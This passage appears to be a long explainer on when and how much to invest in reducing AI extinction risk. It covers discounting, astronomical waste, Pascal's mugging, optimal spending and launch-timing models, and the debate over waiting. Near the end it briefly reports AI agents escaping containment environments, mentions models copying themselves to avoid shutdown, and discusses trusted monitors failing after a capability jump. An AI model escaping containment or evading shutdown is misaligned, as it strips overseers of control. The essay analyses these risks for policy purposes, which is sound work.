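*"Future generations" are already here* (2012), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, points out that pure time preference also affects people who are already alive. Generations overlap, so a rule that favours earlier welfare also favours older people over their younger contemporaries. At 3% a year, a mother's whole life counts for about twice as much as that of a daughter born 25 years later, which few people who are happy to discount "the future" would accept.

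Mogensen nevertheless offers what is probably the best reply to Parfit, which is that we can care less about some people without thinking they matter less. He cares more about his wife than about strangers but doesn't believe she has a higher moral status, and nobody thinks this is a mistake. Parents may likewise favour their children, favour their grandchildren somewhat less, and so on down the generations. A yearly discount could roughly represent how relatedness fades with time. Each person is related to only some future people, but Mogensen suggests that humanity as a whole might be partial to its nearer descendants when it decides about a global problem.

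Parfit had considered this idea and thought that special relationships make no difference to whether we should inflict grave harm. Mogensen answers with the case of a runaway trolley. Many people think it is permissible to turn the trolley away from five people and onto one, but not if the one is their own child. So relationships seem to matter even when lives are at stake.

In *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, Lloyd (2021) defends the bolder view that nearness in time matters in itself. Lloyd imagines a woman trapped in a bunker with two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, the other will kill 6,000 people in seventy years, and she can deactivate only one. Many people Lloyd has asked would stop the earlier missile. Some of them may be influenced by the thought that a town with seventy years' warning could move, although Lloyd's description rules that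 out. Even if their judgement is right, it supports very little discounting, because a rate of about 0.26% a year is enough to favour saving the 5,000.

In a 2003 survey by Shane Frederick that Lloyd discusses, the typical respondent thought that a programme would have to save 324 people in a century to be as good as one that saves 100 now. This implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year, at which the 800 million expected deaths in 50 years still count as much as about 440 million deaths now. Frederick warned that asking the question may itself suggest that later lives are worth less, and 64% of the same respondents said that a death from pollution in a century was as bad as one next year.

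None of these replies justifies the figure of one fiftieth of a death. Parfit also objected that a discount for kinship would have to slow down with time, since people owe something even to complete strangers. Lloyd accepts that this applies to his own view, and says that the weight of future people has to level off somewhere above zero. If it levelled off at a tenth, a 10% chance of extinction in 500 years would count as 80 million deaths. Partiality hardly reduces the weight of a catastrophe in 50 years, because the people it would kill include today's children and their children.

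### The people who would never live

So far the example has counted only the people the catastrophe would kill. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come afterwards, and some philosophers think this is most of what is bad about it. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people that could be. If each of the ten trillion stars in the local supercluster of galaxies could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the figure is about 10²⁹ a second.

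Bostrom concludes that someone who counts future people as much as present ones should care far more about safety than speed, even though this argument seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas anything people do now might speed up or delay settlement by years or decades. If the future could last a billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of one per cent of that time, or ten million years.

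By the same reasoning, the date of a catastrophe is almost irrelevant. Extinction in 2150 would destroy only 100 fewer of those billion years than extinction in 2050, a difference of 0.00001%.

These results depend on not discounting the future. At a pure discount rate of 1% a year, an endless future with a steady population is worth as much as 100 undiscounted years, so lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about one year rather than ten million. People who find even a little pure time preference reasonable can't also rely on the astronomical numbers.

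David Thorstad, who doubts that AI will improve itself explosively, has shown that a steady risk of extinction from other causes has the same effect. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth *v* and that each brings the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is

*V* = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) / *r*

If *r* is 20%, this comes to four centuries' worth. Suppose people remove all of this century's risk but none of the later risk. Humanity gets this century for certain and then faces the same prospects as before, so the value of the future rises from four centuries to five. The gain is one century whatever *r* is. A higher risk gives people more to remove, but it also shortens the future that survivors can expect, and the two effects cancel out.

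Anyone who thinks that the risk is high now and that preventing extinction is astronomically valuable must therefore believe that the risk will later fall a long way. If it fell from 20% to 0.01% a century, removing this century's risk would be worth 2,000 centuries. Some people believe humanity is passing through such a "time of perils". Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, has argued that a richer world would spend more on safety. Thorstad doubts that greater wealth, or settling other planets, would reduce the risk nearly enough. A superintelligent system that people could trust might do so by helping them prevent wars and engineered plagues, but this depends on AI going well, and its probability is hard to estimate.

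Thorstad's argument is a good reason to distrust the largest numbers, but it does not reduce the value of one century of human life, which is still large.

### Tiny chances of enormous outcomes

Large numbers cause another problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging in 2007. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with something far more valuable. Pascal doesn't believe him. But however small a probability Pascal gives the promise, the mugger can name a reward so large that Pascal would gain, on average, by handing over the wallet. If people should always do whatever has the highest expected value, Pascal should hand it over.

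*Astronomical Waste* is open to this objection, because Bostrom writes there that "even the slightest effect" on the chance of eventual settlement outweighs any effect on its date. On his more cautious figures, a billion years of settlement could contain some 10³⁰ lives. An action that lowered the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth would then be worth a trillion lives, over a hundred times the number of people now alive. Nobody can estimate so small a change in risk, and anyone with a story about how their project might help could use this calculation to claim unlimited funds. Philosophers have proposed ignoring probabilities below some threshold, or setting a limit on how good an outcome can be, but each of these rules also has strange consequences.

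People who worry about AI usually reply that its probabilities are far higher than the mugger's. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. People buy insurance against much less likely events. But this reply is incomplete, because what matters to a person deciding what to do is the chance that one researcher or one donation prevents a catastrophe. That chance may be a millionth of a per cent even if the chance of the catastrophe is 10%. One person is also very unlikely to change the outcome by voting, or by joining in many other things that people sensibly do together. A fairer test is therefore whether a whole society would have reason to pay for reducing the risk even if it ignored the distant future.

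### What the living would pay

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which US government agencies value a life when they set safety rules. If avoiding certain death is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than the average American produces in a year. Spending that amount per person over 10 to 20 years would take 5% to 10% of national income every year, before allowing for the possibility that the money won't do much good.

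To allow for it, Jones derives a formula for the share *s* of income that people should spend:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when people spend 1% more on reducing it. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and is about 180 for an average American. With a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

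In the central case of the full model, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's national income would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of national income a year if people give no weight to future generations, and 29.5% if they also care about one future generation the size of today's population.

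Nobody knows whether the assumptions about effectiveness are close to right, so Jones ran the model ten million times with values drawn from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of national income. In about a third of the runs it was zero, either because the risk was very small or because spending did little to reduce it. "The right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now," Jones told Gilson (2026) in an interview for Stanford's business school, where he teaches. Even 1% of US national income would be over $310 billion a year.

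These figures are much better evidence that spending should be large than that it should be any particular amount. Jones draws a comparison with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of national income in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. The comparison is suggestive, but he admits that nobody knows whether that response was the right size. It is also unclear whether anyone could spend $310 billion a year on AI safety without wasting most of it.

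The conclusion holds without astronomical numbers, provided the risk isn't too low. With Jones's other central assumptions unchanged, the best amount to spend falls to zero once the risk over the decade is below about 0.25%. The sceptics in the 2023 study put the risk at 0.12% for the whole period to 2100. If the sceptics are right, people who care only about themselves have little reason to pay for prevention, and the case for it depends on how much future generations count. For someone who accepts the surveyed researchers' 5% or 10%, prevention is worth paying for even without counting future generations.

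The date of a catastrophe matters less than its probability, at least within a few decades. If the danger is 20 years away instead of 10, the best yearly spending falls from 15.8% to 10.2% of national income, but the spending continues for twice as long, so the total is larger.

### If only people alive today count

Jones's calculation leaves out the good that superintelligence might do. Some of it would go to people now alive, who will otherwise die of old age, so they also stand to lose from a delay. Bostrom had already noted in *Astronomical Waste* that someone who cares only about existing people has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying before the benefits arrive. Bostrom (2026) calculates how the two risks compare in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

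The simplest version assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence went well, it would cure ageing, and everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everyone. Launching at once gives people longer lives on average if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

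which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit drops to 33%.

Few people would take a 97% chance of death for a 3% chance of 1,400 years, and Bostrom doesn't stop there. In reality people can wait while researchers make the technology safer. The next version of the model compares the yearly fall in the risk with the one person in forty who dies each year. Here are the best delays before launch for two starting levels of risk, with and without a pure time preference of 3% a year:

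| Yearly cut in the risk | 20% risk | 20% risk, with 3% discounting | 50% risk | 50% risk, with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | Never launch |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 29 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

If the risk is 50% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers the risk by five percentage points, which outweighs the lives lost to old age in the meantime. Once the risk has fallen to about 19%, waiting another year lowers it by less than two points, which no longer outweighs those deaths.

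Discounting has an unexpected effect here. People normally expect a discount rate to make the dangers of AI seem less important. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* it mostly makes waiting *more* attractive, because the centuries of extra life are in the distant future and the chance of dying in a failed launch is not. (The effect reverses if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, since an impatient person wants to start enjoying it.)

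In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest once researchers can experiment on the finished system. On that assumption, the best plan is often to reach human-level AI quickly and pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. He adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls this a case for accelerating AI, and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, and Bostrom's model gives people that age more reason than most to hurry, but he fears that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he is 65. Bostrom himself says that deciding the best date overall would require weighing other considerations. The most important is future generations, which the paper sets aside.

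Even on its own terms, the model supports more caution than a reader might expect from the 97% figure. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work achieves nothing, living people do best to launch at once and accept an even chance of death. If safety work halves the risk every year, they do best to wait just under four years and launch with a risk of about 3%. So people who want to live to see the benefits have a strong reason to fund safety research, but they disagree with *Astronomical Waste* about how long to delay the launch for it. Jones (2023) reached a similar result by a different method in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which examined when people should stop developing AI that brings both growth and a risk of extinction. Jones found that they could reasonably accept quite large risks if AI also reduced deaths from other causes.

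The date of a catastrophe matters most on the view that only living people count. Someone who is 30 now will be 80 in 50 years, with few years left to lose. By 2150 almost nobody alive today would still be living, so on this view extinction in that year would hardly matter. Most people would find that hard to accept in other cases. A man who hid a bomb under a school, with a timer set for 2150, would be doing something terrible even though none of the children has been born. Anyone who does accept it needs a forecast before deciding whether to worry, and the median dates that most forecasters gave in 2026 are well within the lifetimes of people now at school.

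## Is it better to wait until the danger is closer?

Someone can accept that a catastrophe in fifty years may be almost as bad as one tomorrow and still think that people should leave the problem for later. Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, was working for the Chinese search company Baidu when Splinter interviewed him in 2015 for *The case against killer robots*. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Colonists might suffer terribly from overpopulation one day, but nobody can do anything useful about it now. Sceptics still repeat the comparison.

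One of Ng's reasons was that he thought the danger might be hundreds or thousands of years away. As evidence he pointed to translation software, which had been trained on far more text than any person could read and still translated much worse than people did. It has since become very good, though it still has to be trained on far more text than any person reads. His other reason was that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively, which could be true whether the danger was 30 years away or 300. He didn't mind if other people tried. Fortune (2016) reports that he had no objection to committees on the subject but didn't want to be on one.

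Stuart Russell has replied that the AI industry is more like a project to move everyone to Mars with no plan for what they will breathe. That comparison seems fair, because companies are spending heavily to build human-level AI, whereas nobody is trying to overpopulate Mars. Overpopulation would also build up slowly, so the colonists could see it happening and respond. But Russell's version assumes that engineers today can work out what the travellers will need, which Ng doubted.

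### Why later work might be better

Uncertainty often grows exponentially, because each error in a forecast feeds into the next step. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only about twenty days. Inventions are harder to predict than weather. In 1865 Jules Verne correctly predicted that people would travel to the Moon and that Americans would go first, but his travellers went in a shell fired from a giant gun. A government that prepared for the trip he described might have spent a century making giant guns safer. Its work on air supply could still have been useful, because Verne gave his travellers a chemical apparatus to keep their air breathable, and the Apollo astronauts needed one too.

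The economist Robin Hanson makes the fullest case for waiting in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He imagines asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. It would have been absurd for them to found a field of nuclear studies. Hanson thinks a field is worth building only shortly before people need it, because useful work on preventing problems usually begins with a concrete design. At the time, he thought human-level AI was at least a century away.

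Hanson also argues in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Overcoming Bias, 2022) that people who invest their money now, instead of spending it on analysis, will have far more to spend on analysis later. Later generations should be richer anyway, so the same project would take a smaller share of their income. They will also have better tools, perhaps including AI systems that can do much of the research for them.

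Hanson expects failures in the meantime to be small enough to learn from. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stops sending cars to passengers, the firm will notice and replace it. If an AI running a company stops obeying the shareholders, it has in effect staged a coup, and companies and armies already know how to guard against coups. Liability insurance can compensate harmed bystanders.

Hanson allows an exception for "foom", the term for a sudden takeover like that of Yudkowsky's machine in the basement. People could only control such an AI by acting before the takeover, and since nobody could say when that would be, they would have to start early. Hanson wrote in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (Overcoming Bias, 2017) that foom was still the main reason for society to worry about AI at that time. He thinks it very unlikely, because one small project would have to become better at innovation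 than the rest of the world put together. In his review of *Superintelligence* on Overcoming Bias, he compared believers in foom to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and might picture a blacksmith forging himself an industry, then waving it in the town square and commanding everyone to bow.

Hanson may well be right that progress will be gradual, but his advice to wait also depended on when he expected advanced AI to arrive. He said that people should build a field when the time it takes to build roughly matches the time until they need it. Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance about ten years ago, and Toby Ord recalls in his essay for Forethought that he didn't know at first what Dafoe was talking about. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. If a field takes about ten years to build, and many forecasters expect human-level AI within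 ten or fifteen years, then Hanson's test implies that people should be building one now.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor make a more recent case against drastic early action in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They warn that drastic measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence could backfire, and argue instead for resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They think AI will change the world slowly, because companies have to build products with a new ability, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators before it affects the economy. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan says this will take decades, not months or years.

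AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* restated the case against extraordinary measures to control AI in May 2026. It defines an intervention as extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has happened, restricts people other than those who would do the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. It accepts that such measures can sometimes be justified, but argues that AI is a bad case for them. Controls on nuclear weapons work, at great cost, because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and rivals can match the best systems within months. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce for longer would need more and more power over what people may publish and research.

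Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest heavily in resilience now, so this is an argument about which preparations to make rather than an argument for waiting. They also concede that someone who uses AI to attack people doesn't have to wait for the slow adoption that delays AI's economic effects. The same would be true of a superintelligence with its own goals. Decades of slow adoption would give workers time to adjust, but wouldn't necessarily give anyone time to prepare for an AI that can act before it is widely adopted.

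After a year of rapid progress, Narayanan (July 2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't "particularly losing sleep over it". So even his advice depends on how likely he thinks a discontinuity is.

### When nobody can undo a mistake

People usually make a technology safe by waiting for accidents and fixing their causes. Max Tegmark, the physicist, told Scientific American that people invented the fire extinguisher after getting fire wrong many times, but that they should want to get human-level AI right the first time. Other researchers expect the usual approach to work. In the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed, Yann LeCun says that countermeasures have followed breakthroughs throughout history, and that a personal AI assistant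 could block manipulative messages from other AIs much as a spam filter blocks spam. Roman Yampolskiy answers, in effect, that people can recover from cybersecurity mistakes but not from extinction.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why irreversible decisions need special care. Suppose a government can flood a valley to make a reservoir worth £10 million. The valley's wildlife is worth either nothing or £18 million, with equal odds, and a survey will show which within a year. The wildlife is worth £9 million on average, so a government that looks only at averages will flood the valley now. If it waits for the survey, it can flood the valley only if the wildlife turns out to be worthless. Even if the delay costs £1 million, waiting is worth £13.5 million on average, because the government has an equal chance of getting a £9 million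 reservoir or keeping £18 million of wildlife.

The extra £3.5 million is the value of keeping the option open, which depends on the government expecting to learn something and being unable to bring the wildlife back. Launching a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control would be irreversible too, like flooding the valley. If researchers are likely to understand the danger much better in ten years, that is a reason to wait, even if the expected benefits now look slightly larger than the expected harm.

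But precautions can be irreversible too. Nobody can get back ten years spent on the wrong kind of research, and governments rarely abolish regulators. The same reasoning therefore favours delaying a precaution if it is costly and hard to reverse, and if people will soon learn whether they need it and still have time to carry it out. For example, a £40 billion programme might have an even chance of being unnecessary. If five years of waiting will show whether it is needed, and the programme can still finish in time, waiting saves £20 billion on average. If the programme has to start now to finish in time, waiting saves the same amount but may leave the government without protection when it needs it.

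The condition that people will know in time is doubtful for AI. Ord argues in his essay for Forethought that people are unlikely to settle the question of when transformative AI will arrive until it is almost here, when only the bluntest responses will be left. He imagines a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts also find it credible that it won't. Some knowledge also comes only from doing the work, so a society that puts off all research on controlling AI won't find out how hard that research is while it waits.

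The two kinds of irreversibility conflict least over measures that impose little burden. *Radical Optionality* proposes that governments build capable regulators now, give them flexible powers and ensure they can get the information they would need in an emergency. This would cost taxpayers money but put almost no burden on AI companies. As LawAI sets it out, the argument assumes a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years and profound uncertainty about what that AI will be like, but it doesn't depend on a median estimate of when it will arrive. A regulator can still misuse flexible powers, which is the sort of escalation that Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

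### The cost of a late start

Suppose that preparing for superintelligence takes *L* years, and that people can start now or wait *D* years. If they start now, they will be ready after *L* years, and if they wait, after *L* + *D*. An AI that arrives before *L* finds them unready either way, and an AI that arrives after *L* + *D* finds them ready either way. The early start helps only if the AI arrives in between. If *T* is the number of years until it arrives, then

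cost of delay = P(*L* < *T* < *L* + *D*) × (risk without preparation − risk with it)

Suppose *L* and *D* are both 15 years, there is a 20% chance that AI arrives between 15 and 30 years from now, and preparation cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 5%. Delay then raises the chance of a catastrophe by 20% × 5%, or one percentage point. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, that is 80 million expected deaths.

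Starting early is worthwhile because superintelligence might arrive in 15 to 30 years. The chance that it arrives next year plays no part in the calculation. Someone certain that it would arrive within five years would have no reason to begin this particular programme, because the programme could not finish in time.

A shorter delay still adds some risk, though less. If the 20% is spread evenly across the fifteen years, starting one year later adds about 0.07 of a percentage point to the risk, or some 5 million expected deaths. Each further year of delay adds about the same amount, so a government that accepts one more year each time will eventually have waited all fifteen.

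The model is too strict in one respect, because unfinished preparation often has some benefit. If the benefit instead grew steadily, five years of work would achieve a third of the reduction in risk and ten years two thirds.

| AI arrives after | Risk if work starts now | Risk if work starts in 15 years | Gain from starting now | Gain if only finished work helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 8.3% | 10% | 1.7 points | None |
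| 10 years | 6.7% | 10% | 3.3 points | None |
| 20 years | 5% | 8.3% | 3.3 points | 5 points |
| 25 years | 5% | 6.7% | 1.7 points | 5 points |
| 35 years | 5% | 5% | None | None |

Early arrivals now add to the loss from delay, while later ones add less than before, because even work that started late would have achieved something by then. The 20% chance of arrival in years 15 to 30 now adds only half a percentage point. A 10% chance of arrival in the first 15 years, also spread evenly, would add a quarter of a point, making the total loss 0.75 points instead of 1.

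For the imaginary forecaster whose median was 2054, a fifteen-year delay from the start of 2027 loses about 1.6 points if only finished work helps and about 1.5 points if partial work helps too. The totals are close, but in the second case nearly half of the gain from avoiding the delay comes from futures in which AI arrives before the preparations are complete. The nearness of AI starts to matter once an unfinished programme can give people some protection.

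Ng and Hanson could reply that work done later will be faster, because people will know what they are dealing with. Suppose that after a 15-year wait the job takes 5 years instead of 15. Then people who wait will be ready after 20 years, and in the strict model an early start helps only if AI arrives between years 15 and 20. The added risk from waiting falls from one percentage point to a third of a point. A speedup that large would greatly strengthen the case for waiting, and it is probably realistic for some kinds of work.

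The effect of preparation is the least certain number, since nobody has shown that fifteen years of work would halve the risk. If that work cut the risk only from 10% to 9.9%, the original delay would add 0.02 percentage points of risk. A person who agrees with Ng that today's work would achieve nothing should conclude that delay adds no risk, however soon AI is coming.

Hanson asked in 2022 why many people who rejected the foom scenario still thought early work was urgent. The calculation explains how they can consistently hold both views, provided that preparation takes longer than the warning they expect. For example, a five-year takeoff is slow compared with foom, but it would be over before a fifteen-year programme of preparation could be finished.

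### Which work belongs early

Some kinds of preparation lose less from a delay than others. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord called the main reason for delay "nearsightedness". A researcher who spends ten years working to make self-improving AI safe may learn afterwards that another danger was greater, that some other part of the problem mattered more, or that AI companies would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

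Other work is better done early. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, it should find out soon. People who need a degree get more use from it if they earn it at the start of their careers. Recruitment can grow exponentially for a while, and Ord thought that an hour spent on it early might produce a hundred hours of work later. Building up money, skills and political influence early also avoids much of the difficulty of predicting what will be needed, because their owners can apply them to whatever turns out to matter.

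Some research has to start early because it has many stages that must be done in order. A builder can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, no matter how many workers are available. If research on controlling a superintelligence is like that, a rich society that starts late can't make up the lost years by spending more. Ord was less certain about this effect than about the others, and noted that examples from business suggested delays of only a couple of years.

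He concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on building up resources and choosing a direction, and leave most of the specific research for later. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was credible or attract academics to the subject. He based this advice on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and the median among the most prominent researchers was 2050, which left 25 to 35 years.

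Ord's decade ended in 2024, and his median for transformative AI is now 2038, so by his own reasoning it is now time for specific research. He still sees value in slower projects. In his 2026 essay for Forethought, he estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect and that there is a one-in-five chance of transformative AI arriving before then. The book would therefore keep about four fifths of the value it would otherwise have.

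In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a colleague of Ord's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that uncertainty about the date was a reason to do more of the specific research early. He compared work aimed at AI that comes "soon", within 20 years, with work aimed at AI that comes "later", 20 to 70 years ahead. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he reasoned, each doubling of effort should add about the same amount to the chance of solving it. Going from 10 researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so one extra researcher helps a hundred times as much in the smaller group. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, so each of them will have made more difference.

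In his first model, the value of work for soon (*S*) relative to work for later (*L*, which here no longer means lead time) is

*v*(*S*) / *v*(*L*) = [*p*(*S*) / *p*(*L*)] × [*n*(*S*) / *n*(*L*)] × [*r*(*L*) / *r*(*S*)]

where *p* is the probability of AI arriving in that period, *n* is how relevant today's work will prove to be, and *r* is the total effort that people will have put in by the time they need a solution. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at the institute for estimates. The median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplied together they give 3.3, so extra work for soon was about three times as valuable, although the researchers thought AI much less likely to come soon.

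In the second model, work attracts more work, so an extra 1% of effort today means 1% more at every later date. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. The median estimate was that three times as much past work was relevant to the later problem. That gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on the later problem came out about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one. Cotton-Barratt designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that people preparing for a later arrival should mostly try to attract others to the work, while those preparing for an early one should do the research itself.

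The medians hide a great deal of disagreement. With the lowest estimate of each quantity, the first model gives 0.12, and with the highest it gives 153. The inputs have changed since 2015 as well. The "soon" period ends in 2035, and if someone now thinks the two periods equally likely, the first model favours work for soon by 15 to 1 and the second by 3 to 1. Those figures are too high today, because many more people now prepare for an early arrival. Ord told Robert Wiblin in 2026 that work of that kind is still more concrete and more neglected, but that people should keep a balanced portfolio. (How much effort each possible date deserves also depends on how dangerous an early arrival would be.)

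### No fire alarm

Waiting would be a safer policy if everyone could count on a clear signal that it was time to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" that no such signal would come. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who were with two actors who ignored it.

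Yudkowsky's explanation was that smoke is ambiguous and people don't want to look foolish by panicking. A fire alarm is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He thought no event would serve as a fire alarm for human-level AI. Each advance would seem less impressive once researchers understood it, and there would always be something important that AI still couldn't do. Even the builders might not know how close they were. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903.

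There were many warning signs in 2026. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, warned in *Import AI 458* that people might soon be able to build an AI smart enough to develop its own successor (Clark 2026). AI agents escaped from the environments meant to contain them, and LawAI discussed the failures with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In the autumn, METR reported evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier.

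None of these warnings produced agreement, and people still dispute what caused even the acceleration at Anthropic. Yudkowsky's prediction has held up well on this point. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, denying in one line of the list of essays in *At a glance* that any threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. If they are right, there is no single sudden event for an alarm to warn of.

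The part about embarrassment has held up less well. In 2017 a scientist who publicly worried about superintelligence risked looking foolish, but hundreds of prominent people signed the one-sentence statement in 2023, and members of Congress have since proposed a ban. Forecasters moved their dates by decades without an alarm. Most of those who remain unconvinced in 2026 seem to have drawn a different conclusion from the same evidence, rather than to be holding back for fear of embarrassment. An alarm in Yudkowsky's sense wouldn't change their minds, because it only makes acting socially acceptable.

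### Rules that wait for a capability

A government or company can avoid arguing about dates by deciding in advance what it will do when AI gains a certain ability. It might require stronger security once a model can give real help to someone making a biological weapon, or forbid the release of a model that can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published policies that link safeguards to measured abilities. Someone who expects those abilities in 2028 and someone who expects them in 2060 can support the same rule, and if the abilities never appear, the rule burdens people very little. This approach also addresses part of the complaint about precautionary restrictions, because the restrictions don't apply until there is evidence that the ability exists.

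Such a rule works like the watchman at the dam, who is enough only if the wall gives more warning than the repair takes. What matters is the time between the trigger and the danger. METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how long that might be. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the warning is

warning time = *d* × log₂(dangerous horizon / trigger horizon)

Nobody knows what horizon would be dangerous. If it is ten years of working time, and the rule takes effect at the 27 hours that public models had reached by November 2026, there would be a little under three years of warning if METR's trend continues at the recent rate of growth, or about five and a half years at the older rate.

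Three years is enough time to improve a company's security or stop a release, but not to complete a programme that takes fifteen. To give fifteen years of warning even at the slower rate, the rule would have had to take effect when AI could do tasks that take a person about 1.3 seconds, and no government would have paid for a large safety programme because AI could do such short tasks. The rule removes the need to predict a date, but whoever writes it still has to judge how quickly AI will go from the trigger to the danger, which depends on the speed of the takeoff.

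The trigger also depends on somebody measuring the ability in time. METR warned in November 2026 that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, and a company may have a stronger model than any it has shown to outsiders. A careful rule would therefore set the trigger well below the level that seems dangerous, even though this would cause some false alarms.

Preparation can also make the response faster. A regulator that already has trained staff, legal powers and access to the companies' test results could act within weeks of a trigger, while a government that had to create one first would need years. So even people who would rather wait for evidence have a reason to do some of this preparation beforehand.

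## Is the danger greater if superintelligence comes sooner?

Preparing for superintelligence takes time, so the danger depends partly on when it arrives. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for heart disease. The operation is dangerous whenever it happens. A patient who waits may get a more skilful surgeon, but may die of the disease first. Similarly, superintelligence could be dangerous whenever it arrives but more dangerous at some times than at others, and waiting doesn't always help.

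### Why an early arrival could be worse

If superintelligence comes early, fewer people will have worked on making it safe. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) compares arrival by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. The later dates allow eight or eighteen more years of progress in fields such as cybersecurity, mathematics and philosophy, perhaps with help from AI. They also allow more recruitment. The effective altruism movement, to which many AI safety researchers belong, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027, and 6 to 56 times as large in 2045. The range for 2045 is too wide to be much of a forecast, and movements can also shrink.

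Governments would have less experience with AI if superintelligence came sooner. If it arrived in 2027, the world would be much like today's, with few industries outside software using AI heavily, no major US government investment in safety research, and no binding international agreement. By 2035, officials would have worked for years with systems at least as good as today's. That experience might improve their decisions, but the delay would also give other people more time to use AI for propaganda or biological weapons. Forethought weakly expects the benefits of wider use to outweigh the harm.

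An early arrival would probably also bring a faster takeoff. If AI is easy to improve, it will reach human level sooner and then keep improving quickly. AI can also speed up its own development by writing better software, designing better chips or expanding chip production. Improving software is the fastest of these and probably the first that AI will automate, so an early takeoff would come mainly from better software. A later takeoff would depend more on factories, which are slow to build.

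The speed of AI progress matters because many plans for controlling a powerful AI rely on weaker systems that people already trust. These would monitor the stronger system, help train it, protect important computers from it and do safety research. If AI improves gradually, the monitors only have to monitor a system slightly more capable than themselves. After a sudden jump, they might be far too weak to monitor the new system, and people would have little time to notice.

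### Why it could be better

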